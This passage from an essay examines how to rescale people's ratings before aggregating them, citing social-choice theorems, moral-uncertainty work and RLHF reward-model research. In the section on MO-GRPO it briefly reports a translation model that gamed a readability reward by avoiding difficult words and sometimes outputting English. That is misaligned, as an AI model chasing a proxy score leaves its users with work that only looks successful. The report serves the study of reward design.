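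Other proofs assume some form of fairness directly. As Karni and Weymark explain, Karni's 1998 proof assumes that two people are equally well off if each has the same chance of their own best outcome and otherwise gets their own worst. This makes everyone equally well off at the top of their scale, and equally badly off at the bottom. Uzi Segal's 2000 proof, in "Let's Agree That All Dictatorships Are Equally Bad", keeps people's preferences fixed, varies the resources that society has to divide, and ranks lotteries over the possible divisions. It assumes that letting one person have everything is no better or worse than letting another have everything. Fleurbaey and Zuber note that defenders of relative utilitarianism such as Segal propose treating people as if they all benefit equally from their best option because this is fair, without claiming that they actually do.

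Brandl extends relative utilitarianism to people who disagree about how likely events are. His rule averages their beliefs and adds their rescaled utilities. His independence condition extends the condition about redundant alternatives, and a rule that counted Ana twice would also satisfy it. Equal weighting therefore requires a separate premise in his setting too.

Karni and Weymark's joint proof is the easiest to follow. They measure how strongly Ana prefers one lottery to another by the difference it makes to her equivalent chance of getting her best option instead of her worst. Their impartiality axiom covers cases where two people have opposed preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. Society must then be indifferent too. Suppose a switch gains Ana an amount δ on this scale and costs Ben the same amount. By Harsanyi's theorem, society's utility changes by

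(Ana's weight × δ) − (Ben's weight × δ),

and by impartiality that change is zero. Their weights must therefore be equal. Repeating the argument for every pair makes all the weights equal.

Karni and Weymark never compare what society would do under different sets of preferences, which some economists had thought necessary for deriving equal weights. But their proof relies on treating equal differences in probability as equally strong preferences in different people. They ask why one shouldn't instead take the square root of one person's differences and the cube of another's, and they call their own three answers contentious. To support this normative assumption, they quote the economist Lionel Robbins, who held that equal capacity for satisfaction rests on "ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration". They don't claim their theorem is a compelling argument for using the rule.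 One drawback they mention is that adding an option can reverse society's ranking of the others, as answer E did in the worked example.

### Is the range the only fair unit?

In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (1995) argued that this rescaling, which philosophers call the zero-one rule, is the only way to compare preferences between people. He was criticizing the theory that well-being consists in getting what one prefers, regardless of how one feels about it. On this theory, someone who gets their top option can't be any better off, and someone who gets their bottom option can't be any worse off, so it is natural to assign one value to everyone's top option and another to everyone's bottom option.

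According to Weintraub (1996), a reply with the same title, Hausman considered the zero-one rule unfair, though, and concluded from this that well-being can't consist in the satisfaction of preferences. Weintraub answers that Hausman has not shown the rule to be the only one available, and that the last step of his argument would also undermine other plausible theories of well-being. Fleurbaey and Zuber illustrate the charge of unfairness with an example from Luce and Raiffa, in which a rich person and a poor person face small gambles over a dollar and the rule treats winning the dollar as equally valuable to both.

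In 1970, Sen had already challenged the idea that the rule is uniquely fair by pointing out that other scales are just as symmetric between people. One such scale sets everyone's worst option to 0 and makes the values of all the options add up to 1. With the ratings from the worked example, the developer would subtract each participant's lowest rating and divide by the sum of what remains, which is 187 for Ana, 39 for Carl and 14 for Ben. C then wins with 0.84 to B's 0.83, whereas min-max rescaling puts B first. Both methods apply the same formula to everyone, so symmetry is no reason to prefer either.

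The axiom about redundant options can. Suppose there is a fifth answer that every participant considers an exact copy of one of the other four:

| | Winner if the fifth answer copies B | Winner if it copies C | Winner if it copies D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max rescaling | B | B | B |
| Sen's scale | C | B | B |
| Standardization | D | D | C |

(A winning answer ties with its own copy.)

A copy of an answer can't be better than someone's best answer or worse than their worst, so adding one doesn't change anyone's range. But it does change the sums in Sen's scale and the standard deviations in standardization, which shifts influence between participants. In practice, a developer who samples several answers from one chatbot will often get near-copies.

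Sen's scale also gives people less influence if they like more of the answers. A participant who gives three answers 100 and one answer 0 has a divisor of 300. One who gives a single answer 100 and the other three 0 has a divisor of 100, and so has three times the influence on any comparison between an answer they like and one they don't. I find it hard to see why people who are easier to please should have less influence, so I think Sen's alternative is a poor rule. But he is still right that symmetry alone does not lead to dividing by the range. The case for min-max rescaling also depends on the redundancy axiom, which someone who cares about how a person's ratings are distributed between the two extremes has a reason to reject.

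Fleurbaey and Zuber propose another symmetric scale, for utilities that depend on consumption. They give everyone's utility function the same level and slope at the poverty line. They object to the 0–1 scale partly because it rates a cautious person as better off than a risk-neutral person with the same consumption, although they consider risk aversion a burden. Suppose consumption can range from 0 to 100. Someone who finds a sure 25 as good as an even chance of 0 or 100 has a utility of 0.5 at 25, while someone who is neutral about risk has a utility of 0.25.

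### From lotteries to sliders

The theorems take preferences as input. Ines and Tom rated their three answers in the same order and with the same relative spacing, so they have the same preferences if we read their ratings as lottery utilities. A rule in Dhillon and Mertens's setting can't distinguish between them, because converting ratings to preferences removes the difference in the width of their ratings before any axiom applies.

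Raw averaging also satisfies anonymity in the ordinary sense, since the totals stay the same if Ines and Tom trade rating sheets. It fails in the theorems' setting because it uses information that the setting excludes. The theorems therefore can't help a developer decide whether the width of Tom's ratings is evidence of how much he cares. If she thinks it is, she will reject the setting that the proofs assume.

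Ratings may also differ enough from lottery utilities to change the winner. Under the theorems, Ana's 85 for B would mean that she is indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery with an 85% chance of A and a 15% chance of D. If she were instead indifferent at an 80% chance of A, B's total would fall from 1.55 to 1.50, and C would win with 1.52.

A slider seems closer to another way of measuring utility, which Karni and Weymark trace to a 1936 paper by Alt. With this method, people compare changes directly, for instance by judging whether going from C to B is a bigger improvement than going from B to A. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) proves one utilitarian theorem for lottery utilities and another for Alt's, and shows that the two kinds of utility must coincide if the axioms of both theorems hold. But the paper singles out one of those axioms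 as strong, and anyone who thinks the two kinds of utility can differ has to reject it. For example, a cautious participant might well judge B to be halfway between C and A, yet refuse to give up a certain B for an even chance of the other two.

Even if ratings were perfect lottery utilities, the developer would still need to know each participant's best and worst options from the same fixed set. In practice she sees only the highest and lowest ratings among the answers each participant was given. Suppose two participants have the same tastes, and their ratings are spread evenly at random over the 100-point scale. One rates 4 answers and the other rates 40. The gap between the highest and lowest rating will average 60 points for the first participant and about 95 for the second. Min-max rescaling will then usually give more weight to each of the first participant's points, only because that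 participant rated fewer answers.

The proofs by Karni and Weymark and by Börgers and Choo also require that, for each person, there is a pair of lotteries between which only that person has a preference. Börgers and Choo note that this requires more options than people and no two people with the same preferences. The worked example, with three participants and four answers, just meets this condition, but adding a fourth participant would break it. For the 1,394 PRISM participants in Raj's analysis, the developer would need at least 1,395 answers that everyone had rated. Börgers and Choo's full proof needs more than six options per person, or over 8,364 answers. They defend this requirement by noting that there are probably more possible income tax codes than US citizens, but that defense doesn't apply when the options are a handful of chatbot answers.

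*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes a related limit of the 1999 theorem, which does not specify the rule's form when some people have identical or directly opposed preferences. Ines and Tom are such a pair, and any large group rating a few answers will contain many more.

Min-max rescaling still satisfies the axioms in these cases, but the proofs no longer show that it is the only rule that does. For example, two participants with identical preferences never disagree about a pair of lotteries, so Karni and Weymark's impartiality axiom doesn't directly constrain their relative weights. The developer can reply that a rule that is right for three people and a thousand options should also be right for a thousand people and four answers. This appeal to consistency is reasonable, but it is a further premise that she would have to defend separately.

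## Arguments for standardization: equal variance as equal say

The theorems for min-max rescaling use equality between people as one premise among several, but the philosophers William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord treat it as the whole aim. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, they argue that a normalization should give everyone an equal say, and that dividing by the standard deviation does this best.

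MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord write mainly about moral theories, but they believe their arguments also apply to comparisons between people. Someone who isn't sure whether utilitarianism or Kant's ethics is right can hold each with some credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. One popular proposal is to score every option by each theory, multiply the scores by the credences, and pick the option with the highest total. But a theory's scores have no more of a natural unit than a person's utilities do, so the choice of unit determines how much influence the theory has on the total. Theories correspond to participants, and credence corresponds to the number of participants who hold a view.

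Their principle of equal say is that two theories held with equal credence should, in some sense, have equal influence on decisions. They illustrate the need for it with total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's well-being, and average utilitarianism, which divides that sum by the number of people. Suppose we match the two scales in a world with one inhabitant. In the real world, with its billions of people, total utilitarianism will then determine almost every choice that affects the size of the population. If we instead match the scales in a world of 10^100 people, average utilitarianism will determine almost everything. In both cases, the decision depends largely on where we matched the scales and very little on our credence in each theory.

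### Clusters and outliers

The argument begins with pairs of theories that are mirror images of each other. One theory rates nearly every option close to the top and a few as terrible, while the other rates nearly every option close to the bottom and a few as wonderful. It would be odd to give them different amounts of influence. Sen's alternative to the 0–1 scale in effect divides by the distance from the mean to the minimum, which gives the second theory more influence. Dividing by the distance from the maximum to the mean, a rival that the philosopher Andrew Sepielli raised, gives the first theory more. Dividing by the range or the standard deviation treats both theories alike.

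Normalizing by range works poorly for Bipolar and Outlier theories. In MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord's example, Sophie has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to the door, and she can save her family by lying.

Under min-max rescaling, a lie drops the absolutist theory's score from its maximum to its minimum. Suppose the lie would save a family of four, and each life saved is one step on a utilitarian scale of 20 billion steps. If Sophie has 1% credence in absolutism, the lie loses 0.01 on the absolutist side and gains about 0.0000000002 on the utilitarian side, after weighting by credence. She must therefore tell the murderer the truth. The three philosophers find it incredible that she would have to do so even if her credence in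 absolutism were only 0.000001%.

Standardization reduces the absolutist theory's advantage, but it may still not permit Sophie to lie to save the family. No theory's standard deviation can exceed half its range, so a forbidden lie always lowers the absolutist theory's score by at least two standard deviations, or 0.02 after weighting by credence. Saving four lives outweighs that only if the utilitarian theory's standard deviation is below about 200 lives. It can be much larger, because squaring gives extreme options heavy weight. If one option in a trillion lies at either limit and the rest are near the middle, the standard deviation is 10,000 lives, and Sophie still may not lie. Those rare extremes would add only a hundredth of a life to the mean absolute deviation from the median, which doesn't use squares. Sophie's case is therefore a good argument against normalizing by the range, but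 it supports a measure of spread without squares at least as much as it supports the standard deviation.

The three philosophers grant that examples can't settle the matter, and that we can't choose by intuition between the standard deviation and two other measures of spread they consider. Such extremes are also more limited in ratings. The worked example showed that with four answers on a bounded slider, switching from the range to the standard deviation changes relative influence by at most 41%.

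### Say as distance from indifference

The first formal argument treats a set of scores as a point in space. Ana's ratings of the four answers are the point (100, 85, 2, 0). A participant who rates everything the same is on the line through (0, 0, 0, 0) and (100, 100, 100, 100), and has no say, because equal ratings never change the differences between the answers' totals. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord propose measuring say by the distance from that line. They imagine that every theory starts on the line with an equal allowance for moving away from it.

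With ordinary Euclidean distance, the proof takes three steps:

- Subtract the mean from every score. This moves the point parallel to the line, so its distance from the line stays the same.
- The scores now add up to zero. The point therefore lies in the plane that passes through the origin at right angles to the line (strictly a hyperplane, if there are more than three options), and the nearest point on the line is the origin.
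- The distance to the origin is the square root of the sum of the squared deviations from the mean.

For Ana, this distance is 92.1, and her standard deviation is half that, 46.06. The paper states that the two are equal, but the distance is √n times the standard deviation, where n is the number of options. The error matters only when participants rate different numbers of answers, because otherwise the factor cancels. Suppose one participant rates 4 answers and another rates 40, with equal standard deviations. Standardization gives their points equal weight, but equal Euclidean distance would give each of the second participant's points about a third of the weight, since a fixed amount of credit is spread over ten times as many answers.

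Other definitions of distance lead to other divisors. If distance is the largest single deviation, the nearest uniform point is halfway between the highest and lowest scores, and the distance is half the range, which leads to min-max rescaling. If distance is the sum of the absolute deviations, the nearest uniform point is at the median, because moving away from the median increases the distance to at least as many scores as it decreases. The divisor is then the mean absolute deviation from the median.

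These definitions differ in how much say they count a person as using when they hold strong views on many answers. Suppose that Nora rates the four answers 100, 50, 50 and 0, while Paul rates them 100, 100, 0 and 0. Nora has moved two answers 50 points from the middle, and Paul has moved all four. Paul has used twice as much say as Nora if we measure it by the sum of the deviations, 1.41 times as much by Euclidean distance, and the same amount by the largest deviation. Someone who thinks that Paul has expressed more opinion than Nora has no obvious reason to prefer Euclidean distance to the sum.

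MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that Euclidean distance, unlike the alternatives, treats all directions in the space alike. They admit that this is partly a matter of mathematical taste and don't think the argument alone establishes standardization.

### Say as voting power

The second argument is based on an idea from the study of elections. A voter's power is the chance that her vote decides the outcome, if every combination of other votes is equally likely.

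To extend this to scores, suppose the developer has collected many ratings but knows nothing about their totals, and then adds one more participant with a tiny weight p. If she prefers A to B, she can change the winner from B to A only if B's lead is smaller than about p times the gap between her scores for A and B. Because this range is so narrow, the chance that the lead falls within it is proportional to its width. Someone with a rescaled gap of 0.8 is therefore twice as likely to change the winner as someone with a gap of 0.4. Averaged over all pairs of answers, a participant's chance of being decisive is proportional to her mean absolute difference, which is the average distance between two of her scores. To give everyone the same chance, the developer has to divide each participant's scores by her mean absolute difference.

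But a rater gains little from tipping a choice between two answers they rate almost equally. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore prefer to multiply the chance of being decisive by the amount gained from getting the better answer, which is again the gap between the two ratings. The product is the squared gap. Its average over all pairs is proportional to the variance of the rater's ratings, so equalizing that average across raters leads to standardization.

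Measuring a gain requires a unit, but the argument is supposed to supply that unit. The philosophers therefore require gains to be measured on the same scale that the normalization produces, and they prove that only standardization meets this requirement. This shows that people with equal standardized scores gain equally if their gains are measured in standardized scores, but not that they really gain equally.

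The proof also assumes that, before the new participant arrives, every option is equally likely to be ahead, but some real answers are more likely to lead than others. In the worked example, Ben lost most of his influence when the developer added the weak answer E. Under the argument, his dislike of E counts as say because he might have tipped a close contest involving E. But E was never close to winning, so he lost influence over the other answers in exchange for influence over E that he couldn't use.

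Between them, the two arguments support four divisors:

| What counts as say | Divisor | Weight of one of Paul's points (Nora = 1) | Winner in the worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest deviation from indifference | Range | 1 | B |
| Chance of being decisive | Mean absolute difference | 0.75 | D |
| Euclidean distance, or chance of being decisive times the gain | Standard deviation | 0.71 | D |
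| Sum of deviations from indifference | Mean absolute deviation from the median | 0.5 | D |

Someone must therefore choose how to measure say before equal say can determine a transform. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord favor the standard deviation because it is the only divisor that both arguments can support, and because it follows from what they consider the most natural version of each. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) make the same case under the name "variance voting", but they present only those versions, so the book makes standardization look like the only way to give equal say.

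The agreement between the two arguments supports standardization less than it seems to, because both assume squaring from the start. Euclidean distance squares each deviation, and the voting argument multiplies each gap by itself. When the voters are people, there is also a reasonable case for counting only decisiveness. Ordinary elections give each voter the same chance of deciding the result, regardless of how much anyone would gain. A developer who wants that kind of equality should divide by the mean absolute difference. In the worked example, this gives the same winner as standardization.

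### Can one be unfair to a theory?

The philosopher Ted Lockhart had already proposed a version of equal say, which applies min-max rescaling separately to each decision. He compared it with democracies, which count votes equally however strong the voters' preferences are. Sepielli objected that we owe fairness to people, not to moral theories such as Kantianism, and that if a decision is unimportant according to a theory, we should represent it that way.

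*Moral Uncertainty* accepts the objection where theories can be compared, but defends equal say where they can't. If there is no fact about whether more is at stake on one theory than on another, equal say can't be ignoring higher stakes. Making a decision still requires putting the theories on a common scale, and it is better to do so without favoring either.

Sepielli's objection no longer applies when the argument moves to participants, because one can certainly be unfair to a person. But it is also harder to believe that there is never any fact about who has more at stake. Most people would say that a participant who asked a medical question and got a dangerous answer has more at stake than one who disliked the tone of a joke. Equal say between people therefore has to rest on a principle of fairness strong enough to override such differences.

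MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord distinguish three possible aims of normalization, without choosing between them. It might describe how strengths of preference really compare. It might deliberately depart from the true comparison, for example to stop a "utility monster", a person with vastly stronger preferences than anyone else, from always getting their way. Or, where there is no true comparison, it might provide a common scale for an equitable agreement. The three writers disagree about whether equal say tells us anything about how theories really compare.

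A developer who standardizes Tom's ratings ought to know which of these aims she has. Evidence that he cares less than Ines would count against the first aim but not the second. If she thinks there is no true comparison between how much Tom and Ines care, she can't also say that standardization corrected an error in how Tom used the slider to show how much he cares.

### Which options count, and over how many decisions

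Standardization depends on how one counts the options, which is why adding an exact copy of D to the worked example changed the winner from D to C. *Moral Uncertainty* discusses the same problem for moral theories. For example, flicking a switch could count as one option or as two, flicking it left and flicking it right, even if the direction makes no moral difference.

The book responds by giving each option a size. If four options each have size 1/4 and one is divided in two, each half gets size 1/8, and the variance weighted by size stays the same. The same fix works for ratings. If the developer gives D and its copy half weight each when she calculates means and standard deviations, D wins again.

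She still has to choose the sizes. Exact copies are easy to handle, but two chatbot answers that differ in a few words could count as one answer, as two, or as something in between. If she makes no choice, each answer counts once, and the sizes depend on what the chatbot tends to produce. If the chatbot often generates answers that Ana has strong views on, Ana's ratings will have a large standard deviation, and standardizing them will reduce her influence on every comparison.

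MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord favor the broad approach, which measures spread across many decisions together and weights each set of options by how likely it was before any evidence arrived, so that new evidence doesn't shift the scale. People differ in what they consider likely, but MacAskill and his coauthors reply that any coherent way of adding up preferences under uncertainty already needs one shared set of probabilities.

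The narrow approach, which treats each decision separately, can go in circles. Translated into participants, their proof looks like this:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 participants | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 30 participants | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 30 participants | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When only two answers are available, every narrow method gives each participant's preference the same fixed size, so the majority wins. These majority choices can form a cycle, as when B beats A by 70 to 30, C beats B by 70 to 30, and A beats C by 60 to 40. If the three pairs are equally likely to come up, the broad approach gives everyone the same divisor. The totals are then 90 for A, 100 for B and 110 for C, which removes the cycle. But C now beats A even though 60 participants prefer A, because they prefer it by only one point while the other 40 prefer C by two.

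The authors respond to the complaint that the broad approach is hard to apply by saying that they are describing the correct decision, and that which rules of thumb people should follow is a separate question. That is a fair answer in moral philosophy, but a developer needs a procedure, and whatever finite set of ratings she uses in place of "all decisions" will affect how much influence each person has.

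### Equal say in machine learning

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, presented what they describe as the first concrete implementation of these ideas. They trained software agents in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent diverts it onto a track where it hits one. The agent's utilitarian scores count everyone harmed, so they are −X for doing nothing and −1 for diverting the trolley. Its deontological scores count only harm the agent causes, so they are 0 for doing nothing and −1 for diverting it.

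If the agent simply adds the scores weighted by credence, multiplying the deontological scores by ten changes what it does, even though they still express the same preferences. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore standardize the scores, dividing each theory's by the square root of its average variance over all the situations the agent encounters. This broad normalization preserves differences in stakes between situations, so the agent needs less credence in utilitarianism to divert the trolley when more people are on the track. Under a narrow normalization, the agent would have followed whichever theory had more credence, however many people were on the track.

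They also derive this rule from a voting budget. Every theory gets the same budget and may choose only the unit and zero point of its scores, and each vote uses up the square of its size. A theory then gets the most influence by subtracting its mean and dividing by the square root of its average variance. This is the argument from Euclidean distance again, with a budget for squared deviations. The result depends on the squaring. If each vote used up its absolute size instead, the same reasoning would lead to subtracting the median and dividing by the mean absolute deviation from it. Ecoffet and Lehman use absolute size in their main experiments with a second method, in which the theories vote tactically, because it made training more stable.

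Tactical voting did badly in other respects. With a single decision to make, the theory with more credence used its whole voting budget and won regardless of the stakes. When the agent could also choose a compromise that neither theory ranked first, tactical voting almost never chose it, whereas standardized scores produced the compromise when the credences were close.

Standardization also failed when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action, which harms a great many people and scores −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on deontology. Neither theory favors this action, but adding it made the agent do nothing in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley. The effect is easy to calculate for a single choice with five people on the track. Without the doomsday action, diverting the trolley wins if utilitarianism has more than 50% credence. With it, utilitarianism needs about 89%,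 because the new action raises the utilitarian standard deviation far more than the deontological one. The agent could ignore actions that every theory rejects, but that fix fails once it has even slight credence in a theory that favors doomsday. Tactical voting avoided the problem because a theory doesn't have to use votes to oppose an action that has no chance of winning.

Another problem appears only when an agent's decisions affect what it encounters next. Ecoffet and Lehman construct an example with two equally credible theories in which each choice leads to situations that raise the variance of the theory that favored it. That theory then loses influence and the agent switches to the other choice, which raises the other theory's variance, and the cycle repeats forever. This didn't happen in their experiments. A developer who trains a chatbot on standardized ratings, then collects and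 standardizes ratings of its new answers, has set up a similar loop.

These are toy experiments with hand-written scores and one training run per variant. They show how the rules behave, but not how much such effects matter with real participants.

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023), a later AI paper, rejects normalization as a way to stop a theory with little credence from deciding everything. In its example, a firefighting robot must choose between two rooms. Under utilitarianism, which has 99% credence, the left room scores −1 and the right room −2. Under deontology, which has 1%, they score −10,000 and −1,000. The weighted totals are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right, the choice deontology favors. Standardization would send it left. But Szabo and colleagues consider the difference in magnitude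 meaningful, since some moral prohibitions, such as the ban on torture in international law, are supposed to hold whatever the consequences.

They leave the scores unchanged but combine them differently, for instance by using a median weighted by credence. The medians are −1 and −2, so the robot goes left. In the worked example, the medians are 50, 52, 50 and 54, so D wins. As with raw averaging, adding an answer can't change the order of the others. However, a median doesn't reflect how far Ana's 0 for D is below the other ratings.

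*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to reward functions instead of people or theories. It modifies GRPO, a training method in which a model generates several outputs for each prompt and learns to favor those that score above the group's average. If developers add several rewards together before this comparison, the one that varies most dominates the training signal. For two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations with that signal are 0.20 and 0.98. Standardizing each reward before adding them makes both correlations 0.71.

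The team tested this on translation into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Under ordinary GRPO, a small Llama model learned to score well on readability by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and in one example it produced English. An AI judge preferred its translations to the untrained model's 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% when the team standardized each reward. Equal influence is a sensible default here because nobody intended the spread of an automatic readability score to determine how much readability counts.

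Sometimes developers do intend the scale of rewards to encode priorities. *Plan-R1* (2025), a project on planning safe trajectories, warns that GRPO's division by the standard deviation within each group acts as a hidden weight, which can distort training in such cases. If all the plans sampled for one situation are about equally good, the division magnifies differences that hardly matter, just as it magnified the slip of Mia's hand.

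## Rank transforms and pairwise data: what is lost without intensities

Dividing by the range or the standard deviation changes the unit of a participant's ratings but keeps their relative spacing. The rank transform discards the spacing, and so does turning ratings into a list of which answer beat which, as developers usually do before training a reward model. Neither method needs a divisor, but both still give each comparison a weight, which now depends on factors such as how many other answers the participant saw.

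### Adding ranks

Adding up rank points is the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an answer one point for every answer a participant ranks below it. Participants who don't tie any answers all give out the same set of points, so an analyst who wants them to have equal say no longer has to choose which measure of spread to equalize.

The Borda count loses information about how far apart a participant rated two answers. The difference in their Borda points is one plus the number of answers the participant ranked between them. In the worked example, Ana rated B 83 points above C, and Carl rated C one point above B. Neither ranked another answer between B and C, so their preferences cancel exactly. If Ana gave C a 2 because it contained dangerous medical advice, Carl's slight preference for C would still offset her warning.

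Near-duplicates can change the result too. Suppose the chatbot also produced three near-copies of B, and every participant rates all three copies the same distance from B:

| Rating of the copies | A | B | C | D | Each copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copies | 3 | 4 | **6** | 5 | |
| One point below B | 6 | **13** | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| Same as B | 6 | 8.5 | **12** | 11 | 8.5 |
| One point above B | 6 | 4 | 10.5 | **11** | 10.5 |

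When the copies are slightly worse than B, they come between B and C in Ana's ranking but not in Carl's or Ben's. Her preference for B over C grows from 1 point to 4, while Carl's and Ben's preferences for C over B stay at 1 and 2, so B wins. When the copies are slightly better than B, they tie with C in Carl's ranking. This widens his preference for D over C from 1 point to 2.5, and D wins. Min-max rescaling avoids this failure of independence of irrelevant alternatives because the copies don't change anyone's range.

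*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the general rule that an answer's Borda score is the average, over participants, of the share of answers each participant likes less. A gap between two answers therefore counts for more if many other answers fall inside it. If most answers are middling, small differences among them count for a lot, while the difference between a bad answer and a terrible one counts for little.

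### From ratings to pairs

Developers usually keep only the ranking of the answers. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with an example from PRISM, in which a participant asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma" and another names Cyril Ramaphosa, with a warning that this may have changed. The example records that the participant preferred the second answer, but not by how many points.

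Pairs like this are the same whether or not the developer normalizes first. Min-max rescaling and standardization both turn a rating s into (s − c) / d, where c and d are the same for all of a participant's ratings and d is positive. Therefore

s(A) > s(B) if and only if (s(A) − c) / d > (s(B) − c) / d,

because subtracting the same number from both sides, or dividing both by the same positive number, never reverses an inequality.

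The choice between the two transforms therefore matters only if the developer uses the size of the ratings somewhere. She does this if she averages scores, or if she trains the reward model to predict the scores themselves. She also does it if she uses a loss with a margin, such as

−log σ(r(A) − r(B) − m),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) and m grows with the gap between the participant's ratings. The larger m is, the further apart the reward model has to place the two answers. Raw gaps would give Ines a larger margin than Tom for A over C, but min-max rescaling would make their margins equal.

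Filtering pairs by rating gap also brings magnitudes back. Suppose the developer discards pairs whose ratings differ by 10 points or less, because she considers them unreliable. She keeps all three of Ines's pairs but only one of Tom's. If she rescales the ratings first and then applies one cutoff to the gaps, she keeps the same number of pairs from each of them.

### Participants who supply more pairs

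A participant who rates n answers to one question without ties produces n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 4 answers yield 6 pairs and 10 yield 45. The standard training objective, as Liu and colleagues write it, averages over all the pairs without accounting for who made them. A participant who rated ten answers therefore has 7.5 times the weight of one who rated four. Weight also depends on how the answers are grouped, since 12 answers to one question yield 66 pairs, while 12 spread evenly over three questions yield only 18.

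If everyone rates the same answers without ties, the number of pairs an answer wins equals its Borda points. The ratings from Ana, Carl and Ben give 18 pairs, of which A wins 3, B wins 4, C wins 6 and D wins 5.

The developer can also give participants equal say by dividing the weight of each pair by the number of pairs from that participant, but this can amplify noise. Mia meant to rate every answer 50 but accidentally rated one 51. Her other ratings are tied, so she yields only three pairs, while Ana yields six. Reweighting gives each of Mia's pairs a weight of one third and each of Ana's a weight of one sixth, so a comparison Mia made by accident counts twice as much as one Ana meant. Without reweighting, the two would count equally.

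### What a reward model learns from the pairs

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda scores, meaning the share of comparisons each answer wins. They assume unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any reward. When the model fits the data as well as possible, each answer's predicted share of wins equals its actual share. Answers with higher rewards have higher predicted shares, so they also have higher actual shares.

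The Borda order can differ from the order of average utility. In an example from the paper, a company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from students, most of whom come from high-income families. The high-income students slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, while a minority badly need the information. Suppose 80% of the students lose 1 unit of utility when the assistant mentions the grant and 20% gain 20. Mentioning the grant then raises average utility by 3.2 units but loses 80% of comparisons, so training discourages it.

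More comparisons wouldn't help. They would be exactly the same if the minority gained only 2 units, but mentioning the grant would then lower average utility by 0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that when people always choose what they prefer, no deterministic method can always use comparisons to correctly rank options by average utility.

According to the paper, the two orders agree when each person's departures from the average follow the same distribution for every answer and are independent between answers, provided a mild technical requirement also holds. This condition is plausible if participants differ only through unsystematic errors. It fails for the Pell Grant, because students disagree much more about the grant than about other content.

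The paper's simulation shows how differently average utility and Borda scores can rank answers. Its answers are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1. For an answer below 0.8, everyone's utility equals its position on the line. For an answer at 0.8 or above, utility is twice the position for half the population and zero for the other half, so average utility keeps rising up to 1. But the answer at 1 has a Borda score of only 0.55, the same as the answer at 0.45, while an answer at 0.79 scores 0.89. The reward model in the simulation closely followed the Borda scores.

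Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it could be quite dangerous to cater to the people with the most extreme preferences, so they don't claim that average utility is always the better target. They also point out that under the Borda count, participants may gain from misreporting their preferences, for example by ranking a strong rival of their favorite last.

### Intensity from inconsistent choices

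Comparisons can reveal something about intensity if people choose more consistently when they care more. Aouad and colleagues assume this in their work on the sign estimator.

Standard training on pairwise comparisons underweights people with strong preferences. Aouad and colleagues show that when utilities are linear in an answer's features and feature differences are normally distributed, the fitted reward is proportional to a weighted average of people's utilities. Each person's weight is the average of p(1 − p) across pairs, where p is the probability that they choose the first answer. Someone who chooses each answer half the time has a weight of 0.25, while someone who picks their preferred answer 99% of the time has a weight of about 0.01. Because p can't exceed 1, a strong preference adds less to the results than its size would justify.

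In the team's two-answer example, 70% of people prefer answer 1 by one unit and 30% prefer answer 2 by M units. If M is 4, answer 1's average utility is 0.5 units lower than answer 2's, but it still wins 51.7% of comparisons. If M is 100, the gap is 29.3 units and answer 1 still wins 51.2%.

Standard training fits the reward model to the percentage of people who chose each answer in a pair, whereas the sign estimator trains it only to predict which answer most people chose. The sign estimator ranks answers correctly by average utility if people's departures from the average are symmetric, meaning that departures in one direction are as common as equally large ones in the other. The majority then favors whichever answer has the higher average utility.

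The sign estimator corrects the distortion from p(1 − p) when opinions are balanced around the average, but it doesn't protect an intense minority from a mild majority. A 70–30 split between two such groups isn't symmetric, so the estimator also picks answer 1 in the team's example.

Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated personas, built from real people's answers to about 500 survey questions. They asked GPT-4o-mini how likely each persona was to prefer one answer to the other, using 43,834 pairs of answers. The reward model disagreed with the personas' average utility on 12% or 13% of pairs with standard training, and on about 8% with the sign estimator. This is encouraging because the team did not require the personas' preferences to be symmetric. But the team calculated the "true" utilities from choice probabilities by assuming that everyone's noise has the same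 size, so the test can't show whether that assumption correctly measures how much different people care.

### How large the loss can be

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much average utility a developer can lose by using pairwise comparisons. Its measure, distortion, is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method delivers, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means the method may deliver only half of the highest achievable average utility.

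They assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a person chooses A over B with probability σ(k × (utility of A − utility of B)). The number k (the paper calls it β) is the same for everyone and determines how consistently people choose the better answer. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k / 2) × (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k)),

even with unlimited participants. A method called Nash learning from human feedback, or NLHF, reaches this limit. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average in direct comparisons. For the Borda count, and so for ordinary RLHF without a penalty for drifting from the original model, the paper proves that the distortion is at most the square of the same expression.

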